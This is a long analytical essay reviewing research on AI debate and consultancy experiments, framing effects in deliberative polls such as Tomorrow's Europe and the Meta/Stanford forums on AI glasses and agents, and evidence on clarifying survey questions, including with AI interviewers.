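In the second row, 19 people changed to the right answer after the debate and four changed to the wrong one. In consultancy, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. But the debate group started at 41% correct, compared with 50% to 52% in the other conditions, where people judged statements from the same set. The low start was probably chance, and it left more room for improvement. The debate group's final score of 53 right answers out of 92 is not much better than guessing, which would do at least as well about one time in eleven. Participants who began with a mistaken belief about the technology in general improved from 20% correct to 44%, still less than half.

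People in the discussion condition were right 63.0% of the time before they began talking and 62.2% afterwards. During the discussion, six of them changed to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Their final accuracy was higher than the 57.6% after debate alone, but they were already ahead before the discussion, so the difference doesn't show that discussion helped. The experiment could have missed a gain of about five percentage points, but not one as large as the gain from the debate itself. The small improvement among people who talked with AI models could easily be due to chance.

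Discussion with other people raised average confidence from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale but did not improve accuracy. The same happened in consultancy, where confidence rose from 57 to 73. A panel that has discussed a question will therefore seem surer of its verdict than it should be.

These results are compatible with Druckman's. The people in his mixed groups had read different descriptions of the problem, so some had information that others lacked. The people in Carro and colleagues' chat rooms had already read arguments for both statements, so they had little new to tell each other. Discussion may help only when it brings in something that the protocol has left out. If every judge has read the same slanted question, none of them has seen the wording that is missing.

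### Voting instead of talking

The highest figures in the table come from simulated votes. After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates into groups of three, matching those who had read the same one. They then calculated how each group would have voted, using the answers its members had given on their own after the debate. In weighted voting, more confident judges counted for more.

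The 62.5% for majority voting is the share of groups that were right, whereas the 62.2% after discussion is the share of individuals. These nearly equal figures don't show that voting beats discussion. For a fair comparison, Carro and colleagues would also need to count the majority in each chat room after its members had talked. The advantage of weighted over simple voting is even less certain, since it amounts to two more correct groups out of 72. Other results in the data give some support to weighting by confidence. Among people who read a debate without AI models joining in afterwards, those with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

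Simple arithmetic accounts for most of what voting did. Across the three conditions from which the groups came, people were right about 58.6% of the time after the debate. If three judges decide independently and each has that chance of being right, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 ≈ 0.63,

which is almost exactly the figure that Carro and colleagues report. The formula also works in the other direction. When each judge is right less than half of the time, the majority does worse than a single judge. Before the debate, individuals in these conditions were right about 48% of the time, and the groups only 43%. The 19-point gain from voting is therefore partly an effect of this low starting point. The 216 people who made up the groups improved by only 13 points as individuals.

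Voting reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but a slanted question can push most judges toward the same wrong answer, and a vote then makes that error more likely. If a leading question lowers each judge's chance of being right to 40%, a majority of three will be right only 35% of the time, and larger panels will do worse. In the groups where most members began with a mistaken general belief, the majority was right in only 42% of cases even after the debate.

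Carro and colleagues also compared voting with discussion among AI judges, this time using separate panels for each. They used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and told each copy to begin with either a true or a false belief about the technology. Panels of three that voted were right 53.8% of the time. Panels that had to discuss the debate until they agreed were right 44.0% of the time, down from 49.0% before the discussion. The loss came mainly from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree, and 25% of the time when it didn't have to.

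Discussion did help one kind of AI panel, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges came from a mix of five models and had different demographic profiles. Mixed groups also had an advantage in the framing experiments, but here the judges differed in model and profile, and all of them read the same question. Carro and colleagues changed model and profile together, so they can't tell which one helped.

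### Statements that take sides on a disputed fact

Each question in Carro and colleagues' experiment asked people to choose between two statements, many of which took for granted the fact in dispute. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned such flights, which "significantly constrained the existing market". According to the false one, the government paid for exploratory research but later decided that supersonic flight wasn't viable. The first presupposes that supersonic airliners existed, and the second suggests they didn't. A participant who believed nobody had ever built one would tend to pick the second, even if they knew nothing about American policy.

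Carro and colleagues designed the pairs this way on purpose. Before the debate, they asked each person whether humans had developed supersonic aircraft, to see how a general belief affected the answer to a particular question. The belief and the answer matched about 67% of the time. The design also let them use a related question to test whether people had accepted the underlying fact. After the debate on American policy, for example, they could ask whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People answered 58.4% of these related questions correctly, but the range of uncertainty (49% to 67%) includes the score expected from guessing.

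The debaters could have spoiled this design. The two statements about American policy don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can pay for research and also ban flights. The United States did both, funding work on a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the programme in 1971 and banning civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. A debater defending the false statement could have admitted this and argued that the statement was a fair description of the period. The judge would then have had to choose between two experts who agreed on the facts.

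Carro and colleagues held each debater to one general stance, which kept the disagreement clear and prevented debaters from retreating to a safer meaning, as the physics debaters had. The debater defending the false statement had to argue throughout that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. In a debate they reproduce, it told the judge that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist".

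Carro and colleagues imposed the rule in every debate and every consultancy, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed. The rule may have made debate look better. A debater who has to deny that Concorde ever worked is easier to refute than one who can admit it worked and argue about what American officials concluded. Accuracy didn't improve in consultancy under the same rule, but a consultant has no opponent to point out how implausible the position is. Running the same debates with and without the rule would settle this.

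The rule also didn't remove every ambiguity. In the same debate, the debater defending the true statement said Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and the 1973 ban constrained "a functioning market". By those dates, the ban came three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. The statement is still defensible if "market" includes aircraft on order, or if the statement refers to the ban's effect later in the decade. But a careful judge could have noticed the dates, decided there was no existing market to constrain, and picked the other statement, which the answer key counts as wrong. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, and acknowledge that no subject experts checked them.

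The rule would be hard to apply outside an experiment. Carro and colleagues could write a true and a false general position for each topic because they already knew the answer. Someone who asks an AI system an unclear question often doesn't know which underlying fact is in dispute. If the organisers choose the wrong one, both debaters would have to defend positions that miss the point, and the rule would prevent them from telling the judge so.

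## Can the organisers' framing decide a deliberative poll?

In a debate, the organisers write the question and leave the arguments to the experts. The organisers of a deliberative poll also write the briefing papers, choose the experts and draw up the policy options that participants rate. A slant in any of these reaches every discussion group. Supporters hope that a weekend of reading and discussion will still make people's answers depend less on presentation than in an ordinary poll.

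### Answering a survey question

The way people answer survey questions is a plausible reason to expect that the organisers' framing can decide a deliberative poll. Bradburn (1998), in *Polls*, wrote that people work out what a question means, form an answer, fit that answer to the options on offer, and edit it before giving it, perhaps to sound more reasonable.

Deliberation should matter most when people have to form an answer from whatever comes to mind, rather than recall an opinion they already have. Respondents in a typical telephone poll take about 15 seconds to answer a question, and according to Bradburn, what comes to mind depends on the introduction, the sponsor, the wording and the earlier questions. After a weekend spent on the subject, people can draw on many more considerations, so the wording should have less influence. Bradburn expected large changes of opinion on unfamiliar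 topics, and small ones on abortion or among gun-rights activists asked about gun control.

Bradburn gave no data for this prediction. To test it, researchers could write two versions of a question and give each to a random half of the participants, both before and after the event. If the prediction is right, the gap between the two halves' answers should be smaller after the event. But the same model suggests that the organisers' influence could grow. Before the event, people think of different things when they read a question. Afterwards they have all read the same briefing papers, and may all overlook whatever the papers left out.

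Bradburn also doubted that the final questionnaire could capture what participants had learned. Their views have become more complex, but they answer the same closed questions as before. Someone who now favours later retirement for office workers but not for builders has to give a single answer about the retirement age.

### A vote on the retirement age

Tomorrow's Europe, held in Brussels in 2007, was the first deliberative poll to cover the whole European Union. Over two days, 367 citizens from 27 countries discussed pensions, jobs and the admission of new member states, among other topics. Across dozens of opinion questions, views shifted most on raising the retirement age, where opposition fell from 66% to 42%. The share of correct answers to nine factual questions about European issues rose from 39% to 55%. The organisers announced that EU citizens "accept the need for pension reform".

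A drop of 24 percentage points among 367 people is far too large to be chance. But it doesn't show enthusiasm, because the share strongly in favour stayed the same while more people were moderately in favour or unsure.

Barisione (2012) offers two explanations in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*. Participants may have heard better arguments and concluded that later retirement was in everyone's interest. Or the organisers may have presented the issue in a way that already favoured this reform, and some participants went along with it. The gain in knowledge fits both, because people can learn true facts from a one-sided selection.

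### Looking for a frame

In Barisione's method for finding such a frame, the analyst first examines the setting, including who promoted and sponsored the event, where it took place and which experts spoke. The analyst then examines the briefing papers, from the title and opening sentences to the choice of facts, policies and arguments.

At Tomorrow's Europe, European institutions hosted the participants in their Brussels offices. Notre Europe, a think tank committed to European integration, coordinated the event and drafted the briefing papers. Members of four of the European Parliament's eight political groups were consulted on the arguments, and Barisione argues that all four groups held positions the European Commission would have considered legitimate. This is doubtful, because one of the four was Eurosceptic, and the groups left out included the largest, the centre-right European People's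 Party. Barisione argues more convincingly that EU representatives could have taken part as an interested party, alongside others such as pensioners' unions, instead of acting as hosts, because the EU's stated policy was to encourage people to work for longer.

The pensions section of the papers begins by calling Europe's ageing a challenge with "serious implications for the economy". Its column of facts lists only two, both about the population's changing age. The closing questions mention poverty among the elderly, but also the need to avoid "unbearably high contributions and tax rates". The next page sets out four approaches, with arguments for and against each. Of the 18 arguments, only the last four raise fairness, hardship or personal risk. One of these is that people in physically demanding jobs may need to retire early.

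The papers therefore had the same fault as a loaded question, because they assumed that the pension system needed reform and presented only a choice between reforms. Their grouping of the options also mattered. Three of the four approaches would have left pensioners worse off in some way. The fourth combined a higher birth rate, more immigration and easier movement within the EU. Listing these separately would have made the options look evenly split between three that left pensioners worse off and three that did not.

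Printing the arguments for and against side by side doesn't correct this, because both sides can share an assumption. Someone who argues that "raising the retirement age would save too little" opposes the reform but still treats saving money as the goal. "People who have worked for forty years have earned their pension" is a counter-frame, because it describes the issue in different terms. Barisione recommends that organisers ask groups with different interests how they would describe the issue, and then have them help write the briefing papers. Counter-frames worked well in Druckman's experiment, but the two descriptions there were equivalent. "What can we afford?" and "What do we owe people?" are different questions, and giving them equal space doesn't establish how much weight each deserves.

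Barisione acknowledges that the method can't measure how much the frame changed anyone's opinion. It also relies on examining documents after the event, so it can't show whether participants challenged the frame in their groups. Barisione nevertheless concludes that the conditions for the better-argument explanation were "seriously violated". The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the organisers gave the economic view of pensions a large advantage. Europe's population was ageing, and Barisione accepts that the economic arguments may have been the best ones.

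Hindsight is another problem, because Barisione knew that opinion had moved toward later retirement before searching the papers for a frame that favoured it. A fairer test would have several people read the papers without knowing the results and predict which way opinion would move on each issue. Barisione analysed only the pages on pensions, but this test could also cover issues such as EU enlargement, which participants ended up resisting.

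Separating the two explanations requires an experiment, and deliberative polls are well suited to one because organisers already assign participants to discussion groups at random. They could give half the groups briefing papers that start with the cost of pensions and the other half papers that start with what retired people are owed. If opinion moved equally in both halves, the choice between these two frames would not have decided the result. Barisione calls for experiments but cites no deliberative poll that randomly varied its briefing papers or the wording of its questions.

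### The defenders' safeguards

James Fishkin, who devised deliberative polling, lists five conditions for good deliberation. Participants need accurate and relevant information, a balance of arguments for and against each position, and a group that includes the main views held by the public. They also need to weigh the arguments sincerely and judge each on its merits, no matter who makes it. Barisione's criticism concerns the first three conditions, which depend largely on the organisers.

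Defenders reply that the method has safeguards to meet these conditions. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes the safeguards used in America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in 2019. An advisory committee whose members held different views vetted the briefing papers for balance and accuracy. Participants discussed five issues in groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts or decision-makers who disagreed. At the end, they rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Bradburn notes that participants in deliberative polls fill in the final questionnaire without discussing their answers.

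Citizens' own questions are probably the best protection against a slanted frame. Someone in Brussels could have asked an expert whether the pension system was in trouble at all, and Barisione agrees that such questions give other frames a chance to emerge. Vetting is less reliable, because a committee is unlikely to notice an assumption that all its members share. Answering privately protects people from group pressure, but not from the influence of the briefing papers they have all read.

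On average, participants in Dallas moved left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, and right on the economy. This is some evidence against a consistent party bias among the organisers, but a slant on a single issue could still go unnoticed. The 844 people in the control group, who answered the questionnaires without attending, hardly changed their views. The event therefore seems to have caused the shifts, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it was responsible.

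Ten months later, participants had largely returned to their earlier opinions, and the effect on policy views had practically disappeared compared with the control group. Bradburn, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had expected in 1998 that opinions formed through deliberation would be "quite stable". Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal doesn't undermine the poll, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is a good defence if the arguments changed their minds, but if the framing did, the final questionnaire measured opinion when the framing's influence was strongest. The reversal doesn't show which of the two was responsible, because participants could have forgotten either one, and they had also lived through months of a bitter election campaign.

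### Distortion inside the groups

Critics have also worried that discussing politics in small groups distorts people's opinions. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for three kinds of distortion in 21 deliberative polls. The polls involved 5,736 people in 372 groups, which yielded 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. The researchers scored every opinion from 0 to 1 and compared each group's opinions before and after the event. In the table, a negative figure means that groups on average moved in the opposite direction from the one critics feared.

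| Feared distortion | How often it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Members' opinions become more alike | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| The group's average moves toward the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| The average moves toward the initial view of advantaged members (men, the better educated, the better off) | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

These effects are tiny. In a group of 20, two people each moving a tenth of the scale toward the average can make opinions more alike by about 0.015. People still changed their views, since the average group moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other. Luskin and colleagues attribute the small effects to the method's design. Participants don't have to agree on a decision, organisers discourage shows of hands, and random assignment puts people with different views in the same group.

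The study eases the worry about group pressure, but it wasn't designed to detect a slant in the organisers' materials. Suppose slanted briefing papers move everyone 0.1 up the scale. Opinions within each group remain just as far apart. A group that began at 0.6 moves toward its nearer extreme, and one that began at 0.4 moves away from its own, so the two cancel out in the average. The figures for the first two distortions would be zero, even though the papers had changed everyone's opinion. The third would also average out if advantaged members started above their group's average about as often as below it.

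One of the 21 polls, held in Bulgaria in 2007, was apparently the one that asked whether Roma neighbourhoods "breed" crime and disease. These three measures would not reveal a problem with that wording. Luskin and colleagues suggest that future studies vary features of the design experimentally, and the organisers' wording could be one of them.

Movement toward agreement is also hard to interpret. In Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, about 60% of the participants had used ChatGPT. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that participants who hadn't were generally more cautious where the two groups differed, for instance about letting chatbots be offensive. The two groups generally moved toward each other. They may have learned from one another's reasons, or the shared briefing may have brought them together.

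### Americans vote on AI glasses

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI glasses, which can process and record what is around the wearer. Meta lists a guiding question about how expectations of privacy evolve "as Wearables become more ubiquitous", which assumes the devices will spread. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports how 319 participants in the United States rated each proposal before and after deliberation. The table paraphrases some of the proposals.

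| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide on their own what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Glasses choose what to capture but ask the wearer first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| The wearer controls processing and directs every capture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
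| People decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms | 59.2% | 67.9% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| No rules govern use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Workplaces and schools decide about use on their premises | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Companies decide about use at work and school | 23.0% | 34.1% | 51.3% | 50.7% |

The first proposal combines two separate features, "always be processing my environment" and "independently decide when to capture content". Some participants wanted continuous processing for people with disabilities, for example to read printed text aloud, which doesn't require the glasses to save a recording. Someone who wants constant help with reading but no automatic recording agrees with only half of the proposal but has to give it a single rating. The word "capture" is also ambiguous, because it could mean saving a video or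 only taking in an image long enough to read it.

All three proposals about recording are written from the wearer's point of view, with words such as "my environment" and "ask me for permission". In the discussions, participants worried about other people who might not want to be recorded, but none of the proposals lets them say that the glasses should ask the person being filmed. The large majority for user control is good evidence that wearers don't want the glasses acting without them, but not that participants think the wearer's permission is enough.

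After deliberating on the two proposals about use in public, 67.9% of participants supported letting people decide for themselves, while 64.5% opposed having no rules. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 32% held both views. The views can be consistent, because "decide for themselves" can mean deciding within the law, and "rules" might include the social norms that the first proposal mentions. But a company could cite the first figure to oppose regulation, and a legislator could cite the second to support it. The lab's conclusion that participants favoured people deciding for themselves in public is accurate, but it leaves open how much they wanted the law to limit those decisions.

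In the last proposal, "companies" could mean employers or the firms that make the glasses. Support for letting companies decide rose by 11 points for work and school, but by only about one point for public places and hardly at all for private ones. Support for letting workplaces and schools decide also rose sharply, so some participants may have read "companies" as "employers" when the question concerned work. It seems less likely that participants came to trust manufacturers more in that setting alone. Separate proposals about employers and manufacturers would have shown which explanation was right.

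Part of the change came from people who had no opinion at first. On letting people decide for themselves in public, the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 10.7% to 1.7%. Among those who gave a rating, support rose only from 66% to 69%, and the change in the average rating could easily be due to chance (p = 0.163). Support for the wearer controlling processing and capture rose more clearly, from 81% to 87% of those who gave a rating. Bradburn had expected deliberation to have the most effect on people without settled views, and these figures fit that. Those people were also the least equipped to question the organisers' account of the issue.

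Participants rated the recording proposals a second time after imagining that people commonly wear AI glasses ten years from now. For glasses that ask the wearer first, the average ratings before deliberation were 5.57 out of 10 for the present and 5.60 for the future. After deliberation, they were 5.61 and 5.17. For the other two proposals, the gap between present and future ratings stayed below 0.1 throughout. This isn't a test of Bradburn's prediction, because the two descriptions concern different situations and the same people rated both. The lab also doesn't report randomising the order. Giving each description to different participants would at least have shown how much the imagined future affects people who haven't just answered about the present.

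Many participants still had trouble with the subject after deliberating. The share who could pick out an accurate description of AI wearables rose from 46% to only 60%. Just 13% correctly answered a question about the data that language models use, barely more than before. A multiple-choice test may be harder than understanding a proposal about glasses, but these results are a reason not to assume that everyone rated the same thing.

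The forum had the usual safeguards, including an advisory committee that vetted the briefing papers, but its sources of information were closely connected. The committee also supplied many of the experts who answered questions, and more than half of the participants used a chatbot that drew only on the briefing papers and answered only questions related to them. Software moderated the small groups, and 20% of participants agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, though their perception doesn't establish that it did. The lab also had a control group but compares the two groups' answers only from before the event, so the published figures don't show how much opinion would have changed without the forum.

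### How agents should personalise, or whether

Meta's October 2024 forum, with about 900 people in five countries, made a similar assumption. Its guiding question was "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?", which takes for granted that they should. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". It adds that participants supported agents remembering earlier conversations as long as users had control and could see what was happening.

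Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, which houses the lab, gives these conditions more prominence in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. It reports that participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have memory switched on by default or be asked only once. Participants were also less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously if they couldn't see what the agents were doing. Both accounts may be accurate, but support for memory with safeguards doesn't show how many people would prefer an agent with no memory at all, which a company would need to know when deciding whether to build the feature.

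Some opinions also shifted in the sponsor's favour. After deliberation, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents help people become creative. Participants may have had good reasons for both changes, since they had just learned more about what agents can do. Finding out whether they did would require a second set of briefing papers, as with the retirement age. Participants also favoured having agents ask clarifying questions before producing an answer.

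## How much does it help to let people ask what a question means?

Someone rating a proposal about what "companies" may decide has to settle what the word means before answering. Survey researchers disagree about whether an interviewer should help. In a standardised interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and, if asked what it means, may only repeat it or say something like "whatever it means to you". In a conversational interview, the interviewer reads the same words but may then explain them.

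Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared the two methods in a laboratory experiment published in 1997 and a survey of real households published in 2000. Respondents already had the facts they needed, so wrong answers came mostly from misunderstanding the question. In a debate, that kind of error is hard to separate from ignorance of the subject. Neither study involved experts arguing before a judge.

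### A floor lamp from a furniture shop

*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) describes the laboratory experiment and adds three more ways of interviewing. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned respondents and asked 12 questions from government surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. Respondents answered on behalf of invented people, using job descriptions, floor plans and shop receipts that the interviewers couldn't see. Government agencies had published definitions of the key terms, so every question had a right answer. Half of the invented situations fitted the terms easily, and the other half were borderline cases that only the definitions could settle.

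One question was "Has Kelly purchased or had expenses for household furniture?" Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, reproduce the two receipts that respondents might have in front of them. Both are from Katz's Furniture Mart for $149.99, but one is for an end table and the other for a floor lamp. A respondent with the lamp receipt may well think of a lamp as furniture, especially one from a furniture shop, and say yes. The right answer is no, because the official definition excludes lamps. "Furniture" is such a familiar word that the respondent has no reason to doubt what it means, so they answer confidently and the interviewer records the wrong answer.

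The table shows how often respondents gave the right answer under each set of rules.

| What the interviewer may do | Easy cases | Borderline cases | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never explain | Nearly all right | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition if asked | Nearly all right | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| Explain in their own words if asked | Nearly all right | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition if asked, or if it seems needed | Nearly all right | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
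| Explain in their own words if asked, or if it seems needed | Nearly all right | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

The top and bottom rows come from the 1997 experiment. Each group had only about 22 respondents, but a gap of 59 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The explanations seem to have worked because of their content, not just because respondents had longer to think. In 46 borderline cases the interviewer gave only irrelevant parts of the definition, and respondents were right 33% of the time, little better than with no explanation.

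The 28% is so low partly because the researchers chose cases where the everyday meaning differs from the official one. An answer is "wrong" here if it disagrees with the agency's definition, just as a judge in a debate experiment is wrong if their verdict disagrees with the answer key. The overall benefit of explaining also depends on how common borderline cases are, and in the laboratory the researchers made half the cases borderline.

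### Real households

*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) reports a study of how often such cases come up in real life. Interviewers telephoned 227 people from a national sample and asked them the same ten questions about their homes and purchases twice, about a week apart. The first interview followed the standardised rules. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 109 people to a conversational interview and 118 to another standardised one.

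People changed 22% of their answers when the second interview was conversational and 11% when it was standardised. People who said they had bought something also listed their purchases. In the first interview, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second, 57% fitted with standardised interviewers and 95% with conversational ones. The conversational interviews took 9 minutes, compared with 5 for the standardised ones.

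One woman said that five people lived in her home, then noticed a difficulty and mentioned a sister who was at college and came back for the summer. The interviewer, who wasn't allowed to explain the question, asked how many she would say lived there, and she repeated "five". A week later, another interviewer told her not to count people who were away at school, and she changed her answer to four.

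Conrad and Schober had no records to check the answers against, so their evidence about accuracy is indirect. The purchases suggest that the extra changes were corrections rather than new mistakes. In conversational interviews, 90% of the purchases people added when they changed an answer to yes fitted the definitions, compared with only 21% of the purchases they dropped when they changed an answer to no. In the standardised repeats, both figures were close to half. The conversational interviewers also encouraged people to ask about anything doubtful, so the experiment tested the explanations and the encouragement together.

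Conrad and Schober estimate from the extra changes that about 11% of answers concerned borderline cases. The share may be higher, since people sometimes get a borderline case right without help. If explanations corrected 59% of borderline answers, as they did in the laboratory, the same number of extra changes would mean that nearly a fifth of answers were borderline. These were plain questions about bedrooms and telephones, and the agencies had already tested them on the public.

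### Why people don't ask

Respondents who got an explanation only if they asked for one gained about half as much accuracy as those whose interviewers could also volunteer one in their own words. Across the four groups that could ask, people asked in only 47% of borderline cases, even though the researchers had warned them that ordinary words might have special meanings. Respondents in the household survey asked about only 4% of questions, but this understates their willingness to ask, because interviewers often explained a question before anyone could ask.

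Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, suggest that asking what an everyday word means is embarrassing, and that putting the doubt into words takes effort. They also point out that people can misunderstand a question with complete confidence. To reduce the embarrassment and effort, they put the questions on a computer, where respondents could click for a definition. Conrad and Schober (2001), in *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification*, report that people who knew only that definitions were available clicked for about 23% of questions, while those warned that they might otherwise answer wrongly clicked for 81%. But both groups clicked about as often in easy cases as in borderline ones, so the warning didn't help people recognise which questions they had misread.

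Questions about smoking produced even fewer requests. A follow-up questionnaire showed that respondents had misunderstood the key terms 49% of the time but had almost never asked about them. When answering the seemingly clear question "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?", some people counted marijuana, and some left out cigarettes they had only puffed. This wrongly classified about 10% of respondents as smokers or non-smokers.

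People ask what a question means more often when they need the answer themselves. In one experiment that Conrad and Schober describe, participants looked at floor plans, some of which showed a den in use as a bedroom. Some participants had to report the number of bedrooms for a survey. Others had to use that number to look up the rent in a table, so a miscount would give them the wrong rent. Across all the borderline cases, participants looking up information asked for a definition 47.7% of the time, compared with 23.4% for those answering a survey.

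A judge who wants to reach the right verdict is more like the person looking up the rent, but even that group asked about fewer than half of the borderline cases. After a judge misunderstood the question about P and BPP, Irving and Askell let judges interrupt the experts. The survey results suggest that this helps a judge who feels unsure, but does little for one who has misread the question without realising it, because someone else has to notice the mistake. On the telephone, respondents hesitated and said "um" more often in borderline cases, so an attentive interviewer could tell that they might be confused. A judge who types messages to two debaters gives them far fewer such signs.

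### The case for fixed wording

Survey organisations have good reasons to keep interviewers to a script. The methodologists Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione argued that an interviewer who explains a question can lead the respondent to an answer. If interviewers explain it differently, the answers will also depend on who called.

Schober and colleagues asked 11 Census Bureau interviewers to work as they normally did, and recorded one of them in effect supplying a respondent's answer. The respondent had to say whether anyone in the household had a business, and mentioned that Harry had done gardening on the side since he retired. The interviewer asked whether Harry advertised, then suggested that the gardening was "technically" not a business. The respondent agreed, but insisted that it was still work.

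Conrad and Schober reply that a script doesn't remove the interviewer's influence. An interviewer who repeats a question or leaves its meaning up to the respondent implies that the respondent's own reading is the intended one, and usually it isn't. They also found few misleading explanations. In the transcribed household interviews, the conversational interviewers gave definitions for 121 questions, and 116 of those were accurate. But all of these interviewers had spent an hour learning the definitions, and they had only ten questions to master.

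West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) examined the worry about differences between interviewers in a larger study, *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, which compared the two methods in a national face-to-face survey. They measured how much answers collected by the same interviewer resembled each other, which would rise if each interviewer were steering people in a particular direction. Conversational interviewing improved the answers without substantially or frequently increasing the resemblance.

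Agencies could instead write better questions, which works when people misunderstand in the same few ways. In 130 of the 139 misunderstandings about "moving" expenses in the household survey, people counted either their own travel costs or the cost of moving without professional movers. A few extra words would have prevented most of these. But the definition of household furniture has 26 parts, and respondents misunderstood 23 of them. A question that covered all 26 would be very long, and every respondent would have to go through all of it.

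The evidence is strongest for questions of fact. Conrad and Schober did not extend their conclusions to opinions, because explaining a word such as "abortion" might change the opinion itself. A 2020 experiment did find that conversational interviewing also improved answers to opinion questions, according to *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026). But opinions have no official answer to check against, so it is harder to tell whether the interviewer has helped a respondent understand the question or influenced their answer.

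### When an AI system clarifies

An AI interviewer could explain questions to thousands of people, and recent experiments have tested parts of this idea. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, used mouse movements and sweating to detect when 32 people were struggling with a survey, and had a language model offer help at those moments. Accuracy rose from 41% to 62%. The questions tested general knowledge, such as how a turbocharger works, so the model often explained the subject as well as the wording. This matters in a debate, because explaining the subject may give away the answer.

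Barari and colleagues had chatbots interview 1,800 people and sort their free-text answers into categories. Some of the chatbots then asked whether they had understood correctly. Respondents tended to agree, which slightly increased the number of wrong classifications. The chatbots were checking the meaning of answers rather than questions, but the result suggests that a person's "yes" to a proposed reading is weak evidence that the reading is right.

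Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that even good clarifying questions can make people more likely to accept an assistant's mistakes. They gave 180 people everyday tasks with strict requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements. People who had answered the questions felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones.

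Users were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants a professional to fit the lock, then recommend one who can't come for two weeks. The assistant tailored its recommendations to users' replies, so the effect could come from the questions, the more personal advice or both.

None of these experiments tested an AI system that only explains what a question means, so they don't show whether one could match the human interviewers.

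### Who should explain the question to a judge?

No published experiment appears to have varied who explains the question to a judge, so applying the survey results to debate is an inference. The main difference is that the interviewers had no stake in the answer. They couldn't see Kelly's receipt, so they didn't know which reading of "furniture" would produce a yes, and they had an official definition. A debater has a side to defend, knows which reading favours it, and usually has no official definition.

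Suppose two debaters argue over whether Kelly bought furniture, and the judge asks whether lamps count. The debater arguing yes replies that anything used to furnish a room is furniture, while the other says that furniture is what people sit on, sleep on or put things on. Both replies are reasonable, and the judge still doesn't know what the agency meant. In consultancy, the judge would hear only one of them and might take it for a neutral explanation. Informed explainers with no stake in the answer produced the rise from 28% to 87%, so debaters, who do have a stake, would probably produce a smaller one.

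The results from Zheng and colleagues are also relevant to the proposal to let debaters question the judge before committing to an answer. A judge who has just explained what they need to a debater may examine that debater's case less closely, even if every question was fair.

The question-definer in the OpenAI physics debates was closer to the interviewer's role, with no side to defend, but had no official definitions and knew no more physics than the judge. Such a person may not see which detail matters, and accurately explaining the wrong detail barely helps, as the 46 borderline cases showed. The debaters are most likely to know where two readings lead to different answers. It would make sense for them to point out the ambiguity and for someone without a stake, ideally the person who asked the question, to say which reading applies.

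In a deliberative poll, the organisers can say what they meant by a word such as "capture", but they or their sponsor may care about the result. They could limit their influence by writing the definition down before the event and giving everyone the same one. The definition should probably also come before the proposal that uses the word. The dissertation *Clarifying Survey Questions* reports some evidence from a web survey experiment that people were more likely to ignore a clarification if it came after the question.

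## Can a protocol narrow the question before the judge rules?

Explaining an unclear question works only if somebody can say what it means. A protocol can instead replace it with a smaller question that the judge is less likely to misread. "Does the conference schedule work?" is vague and takes hours to answer, but anyone with the timetable can check whether a panel at 10:15 overlaps with a keynote that ends at 10:30. The OpenAI physics debates narrowed each dispute to one claim for this reason. Two papers from 2026 describe ways to narrow a question without a contest. In one, experts work together to find the source of their disagreement. In the other, a person checks a model's claim piece by piece.

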